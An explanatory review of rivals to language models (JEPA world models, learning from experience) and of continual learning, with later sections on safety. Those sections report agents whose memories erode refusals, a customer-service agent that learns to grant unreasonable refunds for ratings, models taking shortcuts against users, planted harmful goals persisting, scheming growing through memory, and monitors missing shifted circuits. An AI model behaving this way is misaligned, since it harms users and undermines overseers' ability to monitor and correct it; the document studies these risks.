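Some of Byrnes's research would remain useful if language models did reach superintelligence. He expects that they could do so only by relying much more on reinforcement learning and continuing to learn while in use, and developers would then need better reward functions too. He doesn't discourage others from working on the safety of language models.

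### Can language models run large projects alone?

Byrnes's claim that language models will never run large projects alone is harder to defend than it was in 2025. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, seven doublings beyond 16 hours, and building a billion-dollar company takes many people several years, so these results don't refute Byrnes's claim. But the trend so far shows no sign of the limit he predicts.

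In February 2026, Byrnes conceded that the power of language models would probably have surprised him if he had made a forecast. He had also stopped saying that they would plateau, since they could keep improving in some ways without ever gaining the ability to build on new ideas in an open-ended way, which he associates with the sharp left turn. He doubted that even millions of language models, sealed in a box for thousands of years, would build up knowledge as humanity has.

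He also suggested an easier test, in which a person spends a year inventing an unusual programming language, publishes none of it, and sees whether a coding agent can use it as well as its inventor. He guessed that the agent would do worse. Researchers could run an experiment like this now, and they would learn more about his claim from it than from another score on familiar kinds of software.

Language models' recent results in mathematics don't settle the question. In a comment under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes says that mathematicians can quickly understand results such as a model's work on the unit distance conjecture, because the ideas fit into concepts they already have. He contrasts this with two centuries of number theory, in which each generation built on concepts the last one had invented. AlphaZero did something comparable for chess and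 Go in training runs of up to 72 hours, and he sees nothing like it in language models so far. The distinction is reasonable, but it sets a very high standard, since most human researchers never start a new field either.

Byrnes admits in the same discussion that he finds it hard to turn the supposed limit into predictions about what language models will do. He is confident that they won't invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy. He thinks they probably couldn't wipe out humanity, but he is less confident about that.

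These predictions are much harder to check than the billion-dollar company example. That example may also have been a poor test of his view, because founding a company relies mostly on knowledge that people have written down. A language model might found such a company and still be unable to create a new science. That would not refute Byrnes's main claim, but language models would already have transformed the economy, and their safety would matter far more than his forecast suggests.

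## World models and learning from experience as rivals to language models

Byrnes expects the method that replaces language models to come from a small group that hardly anyone is following. Researchers in two well-known programs also hope to replace language models, and each program has attracted about a billion dollars. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025, wants AI to learn how the world works mainly by watching it. David Silver, the researcher behind AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want AI to learn mainly by acting and seeing what happens.

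Both programs keep deep learning but reject human text as the main source of ability. The News International reports that LeCun thinks language models are getting very good at writing code but won't reach human-level intelligence, because they predict likely words without understanding the physical world and have no lasting memory of their experience (*Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human data can't contain new theorems and technologies, because these lie beyond what people know.

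### How a joint-embedding model learns

A language model learns by predicting tokens, and many video generators learn by predicting pixels. Most pixels in a video depend on details that nobody could predict. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation of the missing input (a set of numbers that summarizes it) rather than the input itself. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) explains that such a model can learn the path of a moving object and ignore the exact position of each blade of grass. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

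V-JEPA 2 is a video model that LeCun helped to build at Meta. In training, an encoder receives a clip with some patches hidden and turns the visible ones into numbers. A predictor then estimates the numbers for the hidden patches. A second encoder, which receives the complete clip, supplies the correct answer. Training minimizes the error

‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁

where *x* is the clip with hidden patches, *y* is the complete clip, *E* is the encoder, *P* is the predictor and *Ē* is the second encoder. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, and only the hidden patches count.

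If both encoders gave every clip the same numbers, the prediction would always be right, but the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this collapse, training adjusts only *E* and *P* directly, while the weights of *Ē* follow a slow-moving average of *E*'s weights.

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the model and trained small classifiers on top to test what it had learned. It scored 77.3 percent on Something-Something v2, a test of recognizing movements. When predicting what a person in a cooking video would do one second later, it had the right action among its top five predictions 39.7 percent of the time. The previous best system, which used a language model and had at least eight times as many weights, reached 27.6 percent. V-JEPA 2's accuracy drops when it has to predict further ahead.

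The method also improves with scale. More data, a larger network, longer training and higher resolution together raised the average score on six tests from 84.2 to 88.2 percent. The encoder and predictor are both transformers, so LeCun's program differs from language models much more in its training data than in its architecture.

### Planning toward a goal picture

A model trained only to predict video can't predict the effects of its own actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor takes the current frame, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and estimates the representation of the next frame. The training data included no rewards or information about which attempts had succeeded.

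A person gives the resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, a picture of the desired result. The planner samples 800 possible movements, predicts where each would lead, and measures how far each prediction is from the representation of the goal picture. It then samples again around the movements whose predictions came closest to the goal. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the chosen movement, takes a new picture and plans again. The planner can also choose a sequence of movements, in which case the robot carries out only the first before replanning.

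The team tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data, running each task ten times in each. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to copy demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC success | Octo success |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
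| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

In one laboratory, the team also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed the pick-and-place task. It evaluated only a tenth as many candidates, so the test is better evidence about speed than about which model represents the scene better. But speed is important for a system that must simulate many futures before it moves.

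The robot needed a lot of help from the researchers, who tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages and fixed how long the robot would work toward each. Longer plans are much harder, because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The results are a good demonstration of learning from video, but these tasks are far simpler than planning a research project.

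The V-JEPA 2 results also bear on the disagreement between LeCun's program and Silver and Sutton's. A panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues that an agent can't learn how to act by passively watching video. V-JEPA 2 suggests that an agent that has watched a lot of video needs only a little interaction to learn simple grasping. We don't yet know whether the same is true of skills such as running a business.

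### What LeCun's group has shown since

In December 2025, LeCun and several engineers who later joined his company published VL-JEPA, a small model of 1.6 billion weights that combines vision and language. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, a French news report, it matches the best models of about its size on visual understanding, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations.

A theoretical result from May 2026 is more relevant to the program's main claim. It concerns LeJEPA, a version of JEPA with an added training term that pushes its representations toward a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers, up to a rotation, the true variables behind its data, such as an object's position and speed. Planning with the learned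 representation then produces the same actions as planning with the true variables.

Within the class of worlds the theorem covers, the guarantee holds only if the hidden variables are Gaussian and the training data covers the possible states roughly evenly. The researchers tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. The model recovered the joint angles with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.95 when the data covered them evenly, but R² never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from an arm pursuing goals. This is a drawback for building agents, which spend most of their time pursuing goals. Tech Times also reports that current models proved brittle on a benchmark from the same group.

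LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. LeMagIT noted that the company had no product and no research results under its own name. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, says that Michael Rabbat, a coauthor of *V-JEPA 2* and now a vice president at AMI Labs, said in September that the company was still researching and building, and wouldn't discuss product plans. The public case for the program therefore rests on small research models and a theorem.

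### What an explicit cost would mean for safety

AMI Labs says that it wants its systems to be "controllable and safe", and the design gives some reason for hope. V-JEPA 2 learns about the world without any reward and has a goal only when someone supplies a picture. Its operators can change what the robot does by changing the picture, without retraining. A developer could also add terms to the planner's objective, such as a penalty for any plan in which the arm is predicted to hit a person, and the planner would then avoid those plans before the robot moved. Developers can't specify a language model's goals separately in this way, because training mixes its motives into the same weights as its knowledge.

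Someone has to write a cost function that includes everything people care about, which is difficult. AAAI calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for, and adds that self-preservation and acquiring resources help with almost any objective. V-JEPA 2-AC has a harmless version of the problem. Its cost function compares the predicted outcome with a picture of the goal, so knocking over a glass outside the camera's view does not raise the cost.

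Language models had made the problem look easier. AAAI notes that five years before its report, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of steering leading systems with English sentences, such as a request to answer as a peaceful, ethical and wise person would. Such a request works because the model has read a great deal about what people mean by those words. AAAI considers these methods extremely brittle, but a model trained only on video lacks even that knowledge. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting world models to language models so that people can state goals in words. This would restore some knowledge of human values, but the system's safety would again depend on how a language model understood them.

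A penalty also works only if the representation contains what it is meant to penalize. A model that recovers joint angles as poorly as the one trained on goal-directed data would often mispredict whether an arm was about to hit someone. Better planning could make such errors more dangerous, because a planner searches for the plan with the best predicted score, and sometimes that plan scores well only because the prediction is wrong.

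Monitoring would also be harder. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts each frame as a block of about 360,000 numbers, with no words for an automated monitor to check. Developers could train another network to turn these numbers into pictures, but the pictures would help people notice a collision much more than an intention to deceive.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton call the present the "era of human data" and expect an "era of experience" to follow, in which agents learn mostly from data they generate by acting. They give AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, as an early example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

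They expect agents to learn over long streams of experience instead of separate conversations. A health assistant might follow a person's sleep, exercise and diet for months and accept a short-term setback for a long-term gain. Agents would also act directly on the world by running code, operating telescopes or controlling laboratory equipment.

The rewards would change too. In most human feedback, a person judges an answer before anyone knows what it will lead to. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits the agent, because it can't learn a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They want grounded rewards, which measure consequences. For instance, the person who eats a cake can report how it tasted, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. The signals they suggest include exam results, heart rate, energy use, profit and "likes".

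No single signal of this kind would make an assistant useful to everyone, so they propose a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and output the reward as a single number. It might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts for a user who wanted to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wanted to learn Spanish. The user would occasionally say how satisfied they were, and this small amount of feedback would adjust the network and so determine which measured signals the agent optimized.

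Silver and Sutton also expect agents to stop reasoning only in human terms. They think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and an agent that learns how to think from experience might find a better one. The agent could also build a world model to predict, for example, how a suggestion would affect the user's sleep, and use those predictions to plan. This part of their program overlaps with LeCun's, though their world model would keep learning from the agent's own actions.

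Silver and Sutton think that today's methods, with the right algorithms, are already a sufficient foundation for agents that learn from experience, and that these agents could use a language model's computations while they plan. Such a system might count as prosaic AGI in Christiano's sense but still lack most of the properties that safety research on language models relies on.

### Silver and Sutton's case for safety

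Grounded rewards would ease the problem of how people can judge work they don't understand, which is central to Google DeepMind's 2025 plan. Nobody needs to understand a strange move in Go if the program can count its wins. Agents that learned less from people would also be less likely to pick up human mistakes. Silver and Sutton point out that a system trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms.

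But rewarding an agent for a measured outcome rewards every way of achieving it, including the harmful ones. Silver and Sutton include profit in their list of signals, and in 2016 Christiano worried about a company trained to maximize profit. Silver and Sutton acknowledge other risks, including that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret.

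They also claim that learning from experience would have safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes society, while a fixed system may carry on as before. The agent could also notice that its behavior is upsetting people and change course. This is a real advantage, but as with Byrnes's brain-like AGI, the agent might learn to hide what it does instead of behaving better.

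Silver and Sutton also argue that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent started turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. This is plausible for mistakes that users notice early and can reverse, but less convincing for a capable agent with long-term goals, because changing its reward would interfere with the goals it already has. Silver and Sutton could reply that user satisfaction is the top-level goal, so the agent should welcome the correction, but then the agent has a reason to influence the satisfaction reports. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

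Finally, they suggest that experience in the physical world takes time, which may slow AI's self-improvement. Even an AI-designed drug has to go through trials. This seems right for medicine, but AlphaProof could generate a hundred million proofs because checking a proof requires no physical experiment. Much AI research also consists of writing and running software, so the time needed for physical experience would do little to slow AI where rapid self-improvement is most likely to start. The need for computing power might slow that work more than the need for experience.

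### How much of this has already happened

Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post from March, puts the company's first funding round at a reported one billion dollars, the largest ever for a European startup. Investors are backing a track record that comes mostly from his earlier systems, AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero. Silver and Sutton concede that such agents never progressed from simulation to open-ended problems with many unclear rewards.

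Language model developers have adopted part of the program. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which produced much of Olmo 3's gain in math, models learn from experience with a grounded reward, but the experience comes in short episodes and the weights stay fixed after release. In May 2026 Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Gemini at Google, still thought models lacked the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

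So the boundary between these rivals and language models is already blurred. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview of the alternatives, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon and notes that Google DeepMind is also building world models. If developers keep adding parts of both programs to language models, the safety problems described above could emerge gradually, even if neither startup succeeds.

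### What AI researchers expect

The most cited survey on whether current methods are enough accompanied AAAI's 2025 report. It had 475 respondents, of whom about 20 percent were students and 53 percent were in North America. Sixty-seven percent were mainly affiliated with academia and 19 percent with corporate research.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76 percent of survey respondents thought scaling up large language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. But according to Fortune (2025), the survey asked more broadly about "scaling up current approaches", which could include any existing method. If respondents took that wording literally, those who answered "unlikely" might also doubt that a bigger V-JEPA 2 would be enough.

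The result is also weak evidence that transformative AI will differ greatly from language models, because someone who expected it to be a language model with better memory and a few new training methods could reasonably say that scaling alone wouldn't produce it. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) distinguishes among people who think more scale may suffice, people who would add longer reasoning and reinforcement learning to the same kind of model, and people who want to replace it with a world model. The survey question doesn't separate the last two groups.

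The sample also has limits, because people chose which topics to answer. A little over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent answered those on embodied AI, so the 76 percent figure is probably based on answers from fewer than 475 people. Many of them also had strong views about older methods. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. They answered by early 2025, before much of the recent progress in language models.

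More recent expert opinion is mostly found in reviews and individual statements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates two questions that the survey combined, whether scaling will keep improving AI and whether those improvements will add up to general intelligence. It suggests looking for progress on genuinely new tasks, since both sides already expect higher benchmark scores. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a research agenda, leaves open Silver and Sutton's central claim that training on human data confines a model to human concepts.

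In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bet that an undiscovered architecture would be as large an improvement as the transformer was. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that scaling won't produce AGI. The quoted remark doesn't imply that, because a better architecture can exist without being necessary for AGI, and people could use today's models to look for it.

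### Alexander's estimate of when a new paradigm might arrive

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should not assume AGI is far away. He bases this on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb mentioned earlier.

The rule follows from an assumption that people are asking at a random moment in the paradigm's life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose the paradigm is *T* years old. It will end within the next *t* years if its total life is shorter than *T* + *t*, which means that more than *T*/(*T* + *t*) of that life has already passed. The probability of this is

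1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*) = *t*/(*T* + *t*).

Setting this equal to one quarter gives *t* = *T*/3, and setting it equal to one half gives *t* = *T*.

| Paradigm | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of replacement within | 50% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and language models | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 38% |

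Alexander rounds the 5.3 to five and concludes that people who think AGI needs an advance as large as either of these should still give a 25 percent chance that it will come within three to five years. That is about when people who think language models will lead to AGI expect it to arrive. But the rule also implies a 10 percent chance that the transformer will last another 81 years.

Assuming a random moment means ignoring everything else people know about the field. For example, the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Alexander considers this, but replies that research fields usually grow fast enough to make up for it, that AI research is growing unusually fast, and that AI systems will soon contribute. He therefore expects the next paradigm to come sooner than the rule implies. Heavy investment in existing methods, one of DeepMind's reasons for expecting the current paradigm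 to continue, would tend to delay it.

The answer also depends on what counts as a paradigm. If someone considered chain of thought as important as the transformer, the current paradigm would be two years old, and the rule would give a 25 percent chance of replacement within eight months. The formula provides no way to choose between the starting dates, and the choice changes the result more than any of Alexander's adjustments.

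An equally large advance may also not be enough for AGI, and developers may not adopt it at once. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, although Alexander thinks most of that delay went into scaling up. JEPA dates from 2022, and reinforcement learning is much older. If either program succeeds, its basic invention has already happened, and the remaining wait depends on how well it works at a much larger scale.

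## Language models that keep learning after release

Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over months of experience. Developers can move toward this while still using language models, by letting a released model keep what it learns. Such a model could have the same architecture and pretraining as today's models but change enough after release that the results of its pre-release tests no longer apply.

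### Three places to keep a lesson

Suppose an AI office assistant works out that a company's invoices belong in a particular folder. It could store this lesson in its context window, in an external memory or in its weights.

The context window is the text a model can read at once. As long as the conversation about invoices is in the window, it influences every token the model produces. The weights don't change, so the lesson disappears when the session ends or when the software removes old text to make room. Summarizing the old text can make the lesson last longer.

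An external memory outlasts the session. After a task, the agent writes a short note and saves it. When a new task arrives, a search finds the notes that seem most relevant, and the software adds them to the context window. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this as

*y* = *π*_θ([*x*; *M*(*x*)])

where *x* is the new task, *M*(*x*) is the set of notes retrieved for it, *π*_θ is the model with weights *θ*, and *y* is its response. Only the memory *M* grows. The weights *θ* stay the same.

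To put the lesson in the weights, the system turns it into training examples and uses gradient descent to adjust the model or a small set of added weights called an adapter. The lesson then affects the model's behavior without the system having to search for it, but there is no longer a note that someone could read or delete.

### Catastrophic forgetting

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review, describes an old problem with updating the weights: a neural network that learns one task and then another rapidly loses the first. The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than in people. It happens because many pieces of knowledge share the same weights. An update that reduces the error on new examples can change weights that old knowledge depends on, and training on the new examples alone doesn't penalize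 the forgetting.

Test-time training avoids the problem by making the update temporary. The system receives a few examples of a task, creates more by rotating or flipping them, trains briefly on the result, answers, and can then discard the update. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) taught a small Llama model to choose its own settings for this process on ARC-AGI puzzles. When the model only saw the examples in its context, without training on them, it solved none of the puzzles. When it chose its own training settings, 20 percent of its attempts succeeded before reinforcement learning and 72.5 percent afterwards (29 of 40 attempts on eight puzzles). The researchers had selected these puzzles because the model could solve them with the best hand-picked settings. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to manage its own training, but not how well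 it would do on ARC-AGI as a whole.

Zweiger and colleagues also tried lasting updates. In their method, SEAL, a model reads a passage, writes a "self-edit" (here, a list of the passage's implications), and trains on it. The researchers then ask the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text, and use reinforcement learning to favor the kinds of self-edit that led to better answers. A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly before reading anything and 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. Training on implications it wrote itself raised this to 39.7 percent, and to 47.0 percent after reinforcement learning had taught it to write better ones. Training on implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 percent.

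When the model made one edit after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. SEAL is also slow, because testing a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL. The gate measures how much each proposed edit would make the model forget, then accepts, rejects or scales down the edit.

Researchers at Google changed the network itself. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe the transformer as a system with two extreme speeds. Its attention mechanism responds to every new token, while the feedforward layers, which hold most of its lasting knowledge, never change after training. They replace each feedforward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A block with interval *C* adds up its gradients *g* over *C* tokens and then changes its weights once:

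*θ* ← *θ* − *η* Σ *g*

where *η* sets the size of the step. Fast blocks pick up new information quickly and lose it quickly. If a fast block overwrites something important, a slower block may still hold it, and training can pass it back by changing the state from which the fast block starts.

The team tested this by having models learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model, which could only learn from its context, lost most of what it had gained. A version with three extra levels of memory did nearly as well as the ordinary model did when it learned each language separately. The team also trained a new architecture, Hope, from scratch. With 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 58.0 percent on a set of reasoning tests, compared with 53.4 percent for a transformer. The transformer was better at recalling details from its context, scoring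 67.3 percent on one test to Hope's 41.9 percent.

Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, since a network with limited capacity must lose some old information to make room for new information. Their models are very small by current standards. But some experiments started from existing Llama models, which the team converted with 15 billion tokens of further training. If this works at scale, a developer could turn an existing language model into a continual learner without training a new one from scratch.

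*RPMem* (2026) describes a method for storing an agent's memories in a fixed-size set of parameters. The agent answered 86.7 percent of questions about past events correctly right after storing them, and 86.5 percent after later sessions. At least some kinds of memory can therefore be stored in weights with little forgetting, though remembering facts about a user is much easier than learning a profession.

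### What released systems did by late 2026

As far as public evidence shows, released language models still remember through text. When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, some people wondered whether it had started training a separate model for each user. The writer Gwern, commenting on an essay about memory, concluded that it hadn't, because ChatGPT either knew a detail from another conversation or didn't. A search would produce that pattern, whereas training would probably leave vague traces of many conversations. Another commenter pointed out that a model trained for one user has to run on particular machines, while a shared model can run on any available machine.

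Coding agents now keep notes between sessions too. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) compares ten memory systems, paired with models as recent as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and none of them changes the model's weights. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an investor's page about the startup Engram, calls the company's plan to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights "contrarian". That is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Vinyals's remark that models couldn't yet learn from experience.

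### What happens to tests and interpretability results

Each way of learning weakens a different set of assumptions.

| Where the lesson is kept | Does a test before release cover the system in use? | Do all copies behave alike? | Does an interpretability result stay true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Yes, if testers tried similar contexts | They start alike and diverge within a session | Yes for the weights, though new text may activate parts nobody studied |
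| External memory | It covers the model, but not the model with its later memories | No, because their histories differ | As above, but the new text returns in every session |
| Weights | It covers only the starting version | Only if all copies share the updates | Not necessarily |

External memory already makes testing much harder. A developer can test a new model with an empty memory, but after a year there may be millions of copies with different memories, and the developer would learn little about the rest by testing one. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* found that even reliability changes with use. When GPT-4o mini searched a growing history for facts that had never changed, it gave the wrong fact more and more often and rarely answered "I don't know."

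If all copies of a model shared weight updates, they would stay alike, but any harmful behavior one copy learned would spread to the rest. Updating each copy separately would confine the behavior to that copy, but every copy would then need its own tests.

Interpretability results could also go out of date. *SafeEvo* (2026) traces the circuits, or connected groups of components, that lead the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to refuse harmful requests. After several steps of safety training, the similarity between the new circuits and the original model's was only about 0.60. Safety training is different from learning after release, but both update a model's weights. An analyst could rerun the analysis after each update, but a monitor built to watch the original circuit might miss a refusal mechanism that had moved. The study also found more than one refusal circuit in a single version of the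 model, so a monitor that watches just one may be incomplete even before any update.

### Herd's argument that memory changes alignment

Gwern was commenting on *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025), which makes the stronger claim that a system can become misaligned through learning even if nobody tampers with its goals.

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in neuroscience, argues that developers will add memory because it is so useful. He compares today's models to a person with severe amnesia, who knows a great deal but can't learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but most jobs involve exceptions that people learn to handle on the job. Memory also saves money, because an agent can reuse a solution instead of working it out again. Herd suspects that the tasks METR uses to measure AI progress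 happen to need little memory. If so, longer projects may depend on memory more than METR's trend suggests.

He then argues that new beliefs can change what an agent's goals mean in practice. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. An AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people might conclude, while thinking about something else, that some animals or AIs count as people. If it stored that conclusion, it would apply the same values very differently from then on. Google DeepMind's plan called a similar possibility goal drift and set it aside.

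Developers would like to block only the lessons that change alignment, but Herd doubts they can separate these neatly from useful ones. Learning where to file a report and learning how to hide an action both help an agent achieve its goals. An agent that reflects on its memories might also make its values more coherent. Herd calls this "value crystallization" and thinks it could help or harm alignment, depending on which values the agent ends up with.

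Beliefs almost certainly affect how anyone pursues a goal, but the important question is how often they lead a model to an outcome its developers would reject. In the example of the child, better information arguably helped the child apply values they already had. Herd's early signs of belief change in language models are anecdotes, such as chatbots with memory that claim to be self-aware, and he says he hasn't verified them. He thinks alignment work on current models remains useful, because a learning agent would still have a language model at its core, but he sees a gap in that work. He suggests that researchers could start to study it now by giving simple agents a memory and watching what they come to believe.

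### Experiments on safety before and after learning

By 2024, researchers had found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training. People chose the training data in those studies, whereas the newer experiments let agents learn from their own work.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix real software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies that worked. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those notes in its context. Zhao and colleagues compared how often seven models carried out harmful requests before and after receiving notes from harmless web and household tasks.

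| Study | Model | Notes from | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Fixing bugs | Refused to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Web tasks | Carried out harmful web requests | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Web tasks | Carried out harmful web requests | 17% | 23% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Household tasks | Carried out harmful household requests | 21.2% | 29.0% |
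| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Household tasks | Carried out harmful household requests | 30.1% | 39.0% |

The Qwen agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, but its attack success rate rose by only 20, from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Many of the requests it stopped refusing therefore didn't lead to working harmful code.

In Zhao and colleagues' study, harmful behavior rose for all seven models on all three tests. The longer prompt alone might have caused this, so the team replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38 percent of the harmful web requests, compared with 37 percent originally and 51 percent when it built up notes as it worked. The content of the notes therefore mattered. The researchers think notes about completing tasks make an agent more likely to act because they contain nothing about when to stop. Retrieving more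 notes made the problem worse.

Some of the increase in unsafe behavior came from greater skill. The team found that in 18 to 39 percent of the household cases where a model switched from safe to unsafe behavior, depending on the model, the notes had mainly fixed the format of its output. The model had apparently been safe before only because it failed to produce a valid command. The control for length doesn't rule this out, because its extra instructions contain no examples of successful commands. The models probably did become less cautious, but by less than the totals suggest, at least in the household tests.

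Shao and colleagues also studied models that train themselves. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, solves them and updates its weights on the results. Every model they tested was less safe afterward, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In the two models they followed for 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training raised one model's score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its level before self-training.

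Memory can also change an agent's behavior suddenly. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. The researchers used only ten test questions at each stage, and this one case doesn't show how often such changes happen. It still matters for the assumption that trends will provide warning, because a single customer's rating changed the agent's behavior while the model's abilities stayed the same.

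In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models, including GPT-5, often took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the company when given these histories, but never without them. The researchers designed them to be tempting, so the result shows that models can learn this behavior from memory, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

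These experiments support Herd's basic claim that harmless work can change how safely an agent behaves without changing its weights. They don't quite capture what he fears, though. The agents became less cautious or copied a bad habit, but there is no sign that any of them reconsidered what its goals meant. The experiments also used models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may handle memories better.

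### Inspecting, gating and batching what a model learns

The main advantage of text memory is that people can read it. They can also delete it, which restores the system its developer tested if the weights haven't changed. Undoing only some of the changes is less reliable. In an experiment from *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers changed two models' instructions, let 50 memories build up, and then restored the original instructions but kept the memories. The models' answers remained about as far from the originals as when only the instructions had changed. However, the experiment measured differences in wording and meaning, not safety, and any extra text can change a model's answers a good deal.

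Reading an agent's memory helps only if the problem is visible in it. An inspector might notice a note about hiding actions from users, and such notes are worth looking for because *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that a harmful goal planted in memory can survive ten unrelated sessions. But Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe because of notes that were each harmless on their own. An inspector who checked those notes one at a time would have approved them all, so developers would also have to test the agent with its memories in place.

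An agent's memory can also hold safety lessons. When Zhao and colleagues added notes about refusing harmful tasks, GPT-4o's safety held up much better, but it also completed fewer harmless tasks. *RedDebate* (2025) reports a better balance, with safety feedback in memory causing little loss of accuracy on trivia questions and few unnecessary refusals. The two results may not conflict, because answering trivia leaves less room for excessive caution than acting on a website does. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself is even simpler. In Shao and colleagues' coding test, this instruction raised the refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, about a quarter of the way back to the original rate.

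Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* addresses Herd's concern and argues that some of the plausible countermeasures would require relatively few resources. Its main concern is an AI that schemes only occasionally at release, then becomes a consistent schemer through updates to its memory. A test before release could easily miss such an AI, because the AI would behave well on most runs.

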